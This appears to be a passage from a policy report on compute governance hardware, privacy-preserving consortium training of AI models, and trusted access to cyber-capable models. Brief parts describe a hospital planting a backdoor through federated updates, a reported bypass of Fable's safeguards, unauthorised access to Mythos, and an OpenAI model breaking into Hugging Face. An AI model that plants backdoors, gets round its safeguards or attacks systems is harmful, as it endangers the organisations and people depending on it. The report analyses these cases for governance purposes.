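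The states would still have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open-source design, or a new one that the states develop together, justifying each design choice, so that nobody can easily insert a backdoor. If the states trust each other too little for that, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in only one processor would not be enough to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the security hardware might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

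### Why buyers might refuse

An allied government might accept chips under an export licence but reject chips that someone abroad can disable, especially for hospitals or the armed forces. If it bought from another supplier instead, the controls would cover fewer chips and the original supplier would lose business. Aarne and Petrie recognise a version of this problem and would let one bloc build the enclosures for another bloc's chips, but not the guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the operating-licence mechanism could let the first bloc restrict the second's chips in unexpected ways.

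It's hard to say how many buyers would leave, because nobody sells these chips yet, but reactions to the November rule offer a hint. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, DBS Group Research says the rule could shift investment towards places and operators with fewer regulatory hurdles, while an analyst at Macquarie Capital expects a slowdown but not a halt. Buyers will probably tolerate quite a lot while they lack a good substitute. Sharing the keys would reassure an ally that had enough votes to block a shutdown, but not countries without a key.

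Buyers also have reason to fear that the controls will later serve other purposes. A mechanism that limits dangerous training could also limit a commercial rival or provide leverage in a trade dispute. Petrie and Aarne's design allows updates that change the rules for approving future updates, so a group that collected enough signatures once could exclude the others from approving later updates. Members could prevent this by requiring unanimity for that kind of change, but then any one member could block the correction of a bad rule.

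With the November rule, the United States changed what foreign operators may do with chips they already had, without using an off-switch. This supports the fear that governments extend their controls after the sale. It also weakens the case for refusing the hardware for that reason, since the same government can use the law to restrict buyers of ordinary American chips.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

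*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI compute, and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. It rates on-chip metering, the category that includes flexHEGs, as requiring R&D, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

Off-switches would take up little space on a chip. One design that Ansari describes would scatter 10,000 of them across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The difficulty is building something that withstands a determined owner. Ansari warns that a single guarantee processor would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered switches, but would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

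Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If they had started when the assessment appeared in April 2026, the hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for hardware built into the accelerator is similar, at 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Their hope of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction, now looks out of reach. Parts that fit onto existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but an attacker might detach them more easily.

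The delay could also reduce supporters' leverage. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a requirement on them would reach most of the market, but Ansari expects this concentration to decline in about the time the hardware takes to develop. The least mature mechanisms are also the ones an international treaty would need most.

Ansari argues that the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than to make it impossible. This is reasonable for a limit on training, because large training runs take weeks, so the other parties may discover a breach in time to respond. The argument doesn't apply to stolen weights, because nobody can get them back.

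Some cruder tools already work. Cloud providers record chip-hours, hardware types and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates using these records as currently deployable. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training AI or running, for example, a climate simulation.

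A consortium could require its operator to send every member a monthly report of chip-hours by customer, along with the electricity bill. An operator that secretly rented out chips could leave that customer off the report, but would then have to explain the extra electricity use. It could instead attribute those hours to a member, so each member should also compare the operator's figures with its own job records.

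## Training on data that stays with its owner

An operator's log of chip-hours shows how much training a member did, but not whose data it used. In the hypothetical consortium, the hospital network lets the developer train on patient records that never leave the hospitals. The usual method is federated learning, in which data owners train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to its weights. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) gives the example of phones that help improve a face-recognition model without sending anyone's face data to the manufacturer. The hospitals likewise keep custody of their records, but other members may still be able to work out what some records contain, and the hospitals may have no say over the finished model.

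### One round of federated learning

Suppose the network consists of three hospitals, A, B and C, and the developer coordinates the training. A round goes like this:

1. The developer sends each hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends the developer the difference, which is its update.
4. The developer averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and adds the average to the model.

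They repeat this until the model stops improving. In federated SGD, the hospitals send an update after every training step, while in federated averaging they train for many steps before sending one.

Step 1 is awkward for the developer because it gives every hospital a readable copy of the weights. Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *NOMAI*, note that scalable systems with a single coordinator mostly protect participants' data but let participants see the weights. Their own system hides both by having small committees of participants train on secret shares. Each participant needs less than 350 milliseconds of computation per training step, but that is for a model that recognises handwritten digits, so training a large language model this way is probably still impractical. The developer could instead put a TEE in each hospital and accept the risk of tampering, or share the weights as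 in Step 1 only for a model it would let the hospitals keep.

### Hiding each hospital's update

In the basic version, the developer sees every hospital's update separately. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes the same weakness in medical statistics. Hospitals often fit a joint model by sending summaries of their data to an aggregator, which can read each one even if the connection is encrypted. The privacy of the summaries depends on contracts and working practices.

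Secure aggregation lets the developer learn the total of the hospitals' updates without seeing each one. Suppose each update is a single number: 4 from A, 7 from B and 1 from C. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. A and B choose 5, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 3. In each pair, the first hospital adds the mask to its update and the second subtracts it.

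| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 +2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −5 +3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −2 −3 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The developer receives 11, 5 and −4. The masks cancel when it adds these up, so it gets the correct total, 12, without learning that B's update was 7. Real systems use very large masks and modular arithmetic, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the update. They also need a plan for dropouts. If C loses its connection after agreeing on its masks, the developer gets 16 from A and B instead of 11, because their masks with C no longer cancel. The hospitals can prepare for this by secret-sharing their masks with each other.

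The total can reveal information about individual updates, and this risk is greater for a small consortium than for a phone company. Each hospital can work out the average update from the new model it receives. If only two hospitals took part, each could subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's exactly. With three, A and B would have to collude to find C's. For example, if the total were 12 and their updates were 4 and 7, C's would be 1.

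Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to spot. A hospital, or a hacker inside its network, could send an update that damages the model or plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. If the developer sees only the total, it can't inspect the update. A method from Sun and colleagues lets the coordinator enforce limits, for example on an update's size, without seeing the update. This caps the damage from any one member but could miss a small, carefully made backdoor.

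### What updates and finished models reveal

The developer might also want to see individual updates for a worse reason, to recover records from them. In a reference document, Project Tapestry (2026), an effort to train models jointly across countries, cites Zhu and colleagues (2019), who reconstructed training data from single-step updates, and Geiping and colleagues (2020), who improved the attack. Project Tapestry argues that updates covering hundreds or thousands of steps are safer because they dilute the signal from each example. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much could leak.

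Hiding the updates doesn't help either if the finished model repeats what it learned. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it. This attack requires only ordinary access to the model and knowledge of the surrounding text.

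Llama 3.2 revealed few of the details that appeared once or twice in its training data, but 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. A patient's phone number could easily appear ten times in a hospital's notes.

### Differential privacy

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the usual definition. Take two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, whichever dataset comes first,

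probability of S with the first dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of S with the second + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose a result has a 0.1% chance of occurring without a patient's record. Ignoring δ, adding the record can raise that chance to at most about 0.7% if ε is 2, or 15% if ε is 5.

Developers usually train with differential privacy using a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, they shrink (or "clip") any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then add random noise to the total. The privacy guarantee holds even against someone who has the model's weights, so it suits federated learning, where every hospital has them. If one host keeps the weights and members only send queries, the consortium may be adding more noise than it needs.

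Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with ε set to 5. The table shows the share of details they recovered across all levels of repetition, and each model's accuracy at judging how two sentences relate (guessing would score about 33%).

| Model | Recovered, ordinary training | Recovered, private training | Accuracy, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 35% | 0% | 79% → 47% |
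| Gemma 2, 2B | 46% | 0% | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 7% | 0% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma, 1B | 5% | 0% | 54% → 32% |

Clipping without noise was unreliable. It helped with Llama and Gemma 2, but with Gemma 3 it raised the share of recovered details from 62% to 83% when those details were repeated 50 times.

The loss of accuracy, which looks prohibitive for a medical model, is probably larger than it has to be. Noor and colleagues kept the training settings the same for a fair comparison, including batches of 64 examples. Private training works much better with large batches, because the same noise is spread over more examples. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained the Google model of that name with differential privacy from the start, using batches of about 518,000 examples. They detected no memorised text in it, but it performed like an ordinary model from about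 five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3.

VaultGemma also shows that the protection covers only the data used in private training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it revealed 46% of the details they had repeated 50 times.

The hospitals should also check what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε at 2, applies to a single stretch of 1,024 tokens. If a patient's details appear in ten stretches, ε for that patient adds up to 20. The guarantee's bound grows with e^ε, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so it gives that patient almost no protection. For details repeated 50 times, the zeros in the table are evidence that particular attacks failed, but no formal guarantee explains them. A hospital should ask for a guarantee per patient, which requires the training software to group all of a patient's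 notes and limit their combined effect.

### Who controls the model, and what a departing member can withdraw

Differential privacy protects patients from the model's users, but it gives the hospitals no control over the model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) points out that in federated learning the model normally stays with whoever organised the training. The paper studies artists' groups, some of which have detailed rules for their data. For a project by the Serpentine gallery in London, 15 choirs recorded a dataset and consented to its use for training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

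The hospitals are in a similar position unless their agreement covers the model as well as the records. They have more bargaining power than the choirs because the developer needs them in every training round. They should use that power before training starts, since they lose most of it once the model is good enough.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange, because the model keeps what it learned from a departing hospital. The developer can't fix this by subtracting the hospital's old updates, because the other hospitals trained a model that already contained them. Suppose one weight starts at 10 and hospital B's update raises it to 14. Hospital A's training then closes half the gap between the weight and 20, raising it to 17. Subtracting B's 4 leaves 13, but without B, A's training would have raised the weight from 10 to 15.

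The reliable remedy is to go back to the last version before B joined and repeat the later training without B. This could take almost as much training as the original run if B joined early. It also requires good records. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends registering each version of a joint model with its settings and participants, so that the organisers can audit, roll back or delete it. Even then, the other hospitals would have to delete their copies of the old model, and nobody could confirm that they had.

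Differential privacy makes withdrawal less important for a single patient, since the model is nearly the same as it would have been without that patient's record. Doing the same for a whole hospital would require so much noise that there would be little point in including the hospital. Members should therefore treat training as a permanent contribution and keep out any data they could not accept leaving in the model. In return, a departing hospital can keep its copy of the weights unless the agreement forbids it.

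### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry deliberately makes this exchange. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in 2026 so that institutions and countries could train a large model together and each keep their own version. It calls this consortium training to distinguish it from ordinary federated learning, which uses millions of phones rather than a few dozen large data centres.

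The plan in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) has one shared base model and any number of "sovereign nodes", such as national laboratories. Each node trains the base on its own data and returns an update. The project reviews the updates, merges those it accepts and sends out the improved base. Members could contribute data in four ways:

- publish them for anyone to use
- let the consortium train on them without passing them on
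- keep them on their own machines and share only updates
- use them only in their own version of the model, which the consortium never sees

According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), each member keeps ownership of its data and compute, and fully owns any derivative it makes from the base. But a central coordinator decides which updates go into the base. Members with their own derivatives could carry on if the coordinator turned against them, but they would lose later improvements.

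So far, much more of this exists on paper than in operation.

| | Reported so far | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two proofs of concept across four sites | A small base model by the end of 2026; a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 if money, data and compute allow |
| Privacy | Training data stayed at each site | Secure aggregation, differential privacy and TEEs |
| Governance | A prototype that rejects poor updates and caps one member's influence | A legal entity and data rules that partners can sign |

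The trials, which the AI Alliance reported on 1 September, involved BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia. When the team halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is a problem for privacy as well as speed, because the project argues that its updates are safe partly because they are sent infrequently.

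The Indian site also had better hardware than the Australian one. It finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If that happened in a larger run, members with less compute would have less influence on the model, however many votes they had in the consortium.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) promised at its launch to enforce data locality "by design, not by agreement". That claim is fair for raw data but does not yet extend to what training updates reveal, since the project's technical website still lists analyzing such leaks among a work group's tasks. The prototype's description, Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, disclaims formal privacy.

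The project will also have to resolve a conflict in the plans. Workshop participants wanted maintainers to review each member's updates and be able to roll them back, but secure aggregation would hide those updates from the maintainers. The consortium could limit the review to automatic checks, which would give up some scrutiny, or let a few trusted reviewers see the updates inside a TEE, which would give up some privacy.

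### Rules that a site's software can enforce

Each hospital runs the training on its own machines and can refuse the coordinator's requests. NVIDIA FLARE, a program for federated learning, lets each site write its own policy in configuration files, which the site's software applies automatically. The policy determines who may do what, how much of the site's computing power they may use and how the software protects sensitive information. For example, a hospital could let the developer submit training jobs but require its own staff to review the code before any job runs.

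Each such program has its own policy format, so a hospital in several consortia may have to write the same rule several times. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) proposes common machine-readable policies. MLCommons leads the effort, with contributors from NVIDIA, Intel and others. A researcher first collects the evidence that the policy requires, such as signatures or proof that a machine has a TEE. A policy engine checks the evidence and issues a permit. The software guarding the data only has to check the permit, so the hospital can change its policy without reinstalling that software.

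In one of their examples, a hospital allows federated averaging but forbids federated SGD, because updates from longer training are less vulnerable to privacy attacks. It also requires at least one other data provider to take part. That minimum is too low, since with two providers each can work out the other's update. A stricter rule for hospital A might allow a training job only if:

- it uses federated averaging with secure aggregation
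- at least four other hospitals take part
- the software guarantees a stated ε per patient
- the hospital's ethics committee has signed the request

Software can check all of these, provided someone has vetted the privacy code and confirmed that the other hospitals are independent. It can't determine whether the researchers will use the model as they promised, and Kassem and colleagues leave that to a trusted third party. The members also have to trust whoever runs the policy engine. Kassem and colleagues suggest running the engine in TEEs, with a shared log that no single member can alter.

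### Sending the question to the data

Some members need an answer from the data but not a model trained on it. They can send their code to the owner, who checks it, runs it and returns only the result. Beers and Toner describe how outside researchers used this method in 2023 to study Dailymotion, a French video platform. The study was part of work by the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to reduce the effects of extremist content online.

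The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm gave extra promotion to sexually suggestive videos. The data Dailymotion put on a secure server included each video's title and tags, and how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. Dailymotion gave the researchers fake data in the same format to write and test their code with. They submitted the code with an explanation of what it would do, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

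Because the researchers never saw the data, neither side needed a lengthy legal review. The researchers also had nothing of their own to keep secret, so they didn't need the trusted execution environment (TEE) that the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic later used.

Reading each request doesn't always protect individuals. Suppose a researcher asks a hospital how many patients on a ward have HIV, and later asks the same about everyone on the ward except the patient in bed 12. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether that patient has HIV, even though each question looks harmless by itself. Differential privacy deals with this by adding noise to the answers and limiting how many a researcher can get. The Christchurch Call's audits of Dailymotion and LinkedIn also used differential privacy, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

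The owner keeps a lot of power under this method because it can refuse any question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners had this right in every deployment up to then. A hospital needs it to protect patients, but a company could use it to block a question that might embarrass it. Dailymotion's reassuring result would be stronger evidence if someone else had chosen the question. The owner also supplies the data, and could leave out inconvenient records without the researchers noticing.

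Beers and Toner suggest the law could require owners to accept important research. They cite an American bill that would make social media companies give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A consortium's contract could similarly list questions that every member must answer, such as how often the model misreads scans at each hospital, and require written reasons for refusing any others. A panel could hear appeals, but a hospital that lost one would still hold the data and could refuse to run the code. The agreement would therefore also need a penalty, such as suspending the hospital's access to the shared model.

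## Who may use models and tools that can find and exploit software flaws

A provider that reads a request to a cyber-capable model can't tell from it what the user will do with the answer. The provider therefore learns much less than a hospital that reads a researcher's code before running it, because the hospital can see what the code will do with patient records.

A cyber-capable model searches software for flaws and can work out how to exploit them, so it can help attackers as well as defenders. A bank's engineer and a thief could ask it to check the same login page and get the same correct answer, which the engineer would use to repair the page and the thief would use to break in. Most security tools in a consortium don't have this problem. Encryption, login checks, query filters and attestation protect the AI system itself, and members can share them fairly freely because an encryption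 program, for example, doesn't help anyone break into a bank. The US AI export programme includes such tools in the packages it promotes.

Cycode, a security company that Anthropic has vetted, says Anthropic blocks everybody from work that has almost no innocent purpose, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic treats other work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable, as dual-use and allows it for vetted users. Much of defenders' daily work is dual-use, so the provider has to judge the user instead of the request.

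### How Anthropic and OpenAI admit users

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The work included penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

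In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

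Since 6 October, vetted users have applied through a broader programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
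| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government helps review each applicant |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. Red teams, which play the attacker, also need evidence of their work or qualifications, and their organisations must attest to background checks and secure devices. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier.

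OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and register a physical security key, so that a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Approval relaxes the safeguards only on some models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but only Red users get relaxed safeguards on the stronger Astra. Organisations need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts their requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

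These checks can fail. OpenAI withdrew access from some Blue users after it found a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their own security controls, so a careless applicant could overstate them.

Approval also doesn't pass from one consortium member to another. In the invented consortium, the cyber agency lets named engineers at the developer and the operator use its flaw-finding tool. If the tool ran on Claude, each company would have to apply for its own approval. The agency could test the hospital's systems as a "managed service" if it got separate approval. Its staff would give the hospital finished reports, and the hospital could not prompt the model or see its raw output.

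OpenAI's terms similarly forbid customers from sharing credentials or selling access to the model's abilities without written consent. Customers must cover third-party claims that arise from forbidden use of their credentials, and the usual cap on liability doesn't apply. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to this, so in a mixed consortium the hospital could face a risk that the cyber agency doesn't.

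The providers can also suspend users at their discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this gives AI companies influence over which security firms can compete. A consortium that relies on one of these providers for its defence should at least ask for written reasons for any suspension and a way to appeal.

### Who holds a flaw until somebody fixes it

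Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations for internal use. When members search for software flaws, retaining the data also creates a security risk, because anyone who holds it can learn about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

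Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for this confidentiality. It protected them from embarrassment and attack, but a hospital outside the programme could have run the same faulty software as a partner without learning of the flaw. In May, Anthropic let partners share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure norms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes that lawmakers had raised concerns that secrecy could hinder other defenders.

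When Anthropic finds a flaw itself, it reports it to the people who maintain the software and gives them 90 days before it publishes. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

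Deadlines stop maintainers from ignoring a report, but they also make some flaws public before anyone has fixed them. That matters because fixes have been slow. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026, and the table gives the breakdown from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

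| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 patched flaws as damning, which is a little unfair. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 reported flaws as patched, including the 217. By that count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, instead of 4%. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

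Both counts leave out what partners find in their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. An organisation that owns its code can fix it without waiting for a volunteer, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The ledger is therefore better evidence about open-source maintainers than about Glasswing as a whole.

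The maintainers do seem overloaded. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They also spend time on false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 published by then, he had judged that 19 described no vulnerability, had confirmed six as low in severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that it rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

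By Anthropic's count, about 4,450 reported flaws still had no known patch. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real but sent only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Duplicates probably explain part of this gap, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. Anthropic and the six firms it employs therefore hold a large stock of exploitable flaws, which a spy agency might want at least as much as the model's weights.

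Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's details, which records the finding without revealing it. Once the details become public, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't change them after publishing the hash. The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date in the ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

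A consortium will need stricter rules if one of its members is a cyber agency. Suppose the agency's tool finds a flaw in the software that runs the hospital's scanners. The agency might want to keep the flaw secret so that it can spy on foreign hospitals that use the same software. The members should agree in advance that whoever finds a flaw will tell the vendor within a few days. Members that run the software should get a warning and a temporary workaround, without the details an attacker would need. The agency shouldn't be able to extend the deadline on its own.

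### How boundaries by person, organisation and state held up in 2026

Glasswing granted access by organisation, but the Discord group that reportedly gained access to Mythos on its first day included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. A trustworthy company can have an untrustworthy account holder, which is a good reason to cap the number of users, as Anthropic now does in its higher tiers.

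The US government then tried to restrict access by nationality. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, former Defense Department official Matthew Ferren writes that the White House reportedly acted because unauthorised parties had reached restricted models and users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. Anthropic had recently launched Fable 5 for general use, with dual-use cyber work blocked, and Mythos 5 for selected organisations.

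On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Providers' records are poorly suited to such an order. An account may show a user's employer, payment card and location, but these details would look much the same for a French engineer at a New York bank and an American colleague. Under US export rules, giving the French engineer controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to France. Anthropic's October checks would help only a little, because the company accepts driver's licences, which foreigners can hold, and verifies the organisation and the person applying rather than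 every user's nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the government's alarm to someone getting around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If this account is right, the government treated a routine defensive request as a dangerous bypass. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

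The shutdown overlapped with the G7 summit in France, where leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. A diplomatic source told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Trusting a country could give access to all its hospitals but also to any front company registered there, while trusting a company would give access to employees of many nationalities, whom the June order had just excluded. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

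The government first restored access by organisation. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 under separate approval. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The 18-day dispute therefore ended without anyone having shown how to screen users by nationality.

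The US government still decided which allies could use the restricted models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could initially run evaluations of Mythos, while other European governments demanded access. American agencies were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. An ally might reasonably worry that the United States, which controlled its access to Mythos for defence, was also learning to use it against others.

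Even Britain's access was insecure. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but in September the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety tester is most useful before a release, so an interruption of even a few weeks could make it miss a model entirely.

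A consortium can choose which people and organisations to admit, but the developer's government can overrule it within hours. In June, Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled the models that night. A consortium with members from several countries could keep separate accounts for each member and country, so that an order against some users doesn't force the provider to cut off everyone. To comply with an order like the one in June, it would also need to record each user's nationality, which raises problems of privacy and discrimination. Members should decide whether to collect this information before an order arrives, because there may be little time afterwards.

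### A victim that couldn't analyse its own breach

When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had every right to investigate, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked its logs because the logs contained the intruder's malicious commands. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI disclosed it five days later.

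A trusted-access programme solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense tier, as revised in October, covers incident response, but the target for deciding on applications is two days, and a company under attack can't wait that long. Organisations would therefore need approval before an attack, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals. The provider might also retain the logs, so a victim may be better off running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

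OpenMined suggests that providers could make verified exceptions. Hugging Face would have proved that the logs came from its own infrastructure and that an authorised team was analysing them, and the provider could then have relaxed its safeguards for that purpose. This is a good idea, but such proof is least reliable during a breach, because the intruder may control the same machines or a stolen staff account. The provider could reduce this risk by letting the model explain the logs but not write new attack code.

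A consortium could set this up in advance by registering an incident team, giving each person on it a physical security key, and testing the exception with old logs. Members should also keep a capable model on their own hardware, since an attack might disable their connection to the provider.

### Whether more defenders should have direct access

Anthropic and Ferren both want many more defenders to benefit from these models. They disagree mainly about how much misuse to risk in pursuing that goal. The table sets out their arguments.

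| | For narrow access | For wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safeguards can't yet prevent serious harm | Defenders gain more than attackers, even if some misuse occurs |
| Time | A head start lets defenders fix flaws before attackers have similar models | The head start is short, so as many defenders as possible should use it |
| Need | A few organisations maintain the software that most people rely on | Hundreds of thousands of organisations need protection |
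| Fixing | Maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle | More defenders could also write and install more patches |

Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards against misuse to release such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Fable later went through thousands of hours of testing, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses most of the safeguards at once. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually.

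Ferren replies that defenders should have the tools even if malicious actors also gain access. Open-source software and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are precedents for this view because both improve security despite revealing weaknesses. But the comparison works only if defenders can act on what they learn, and a volunteer with 45 reports is much less able to do that than a software company that pays for a few.

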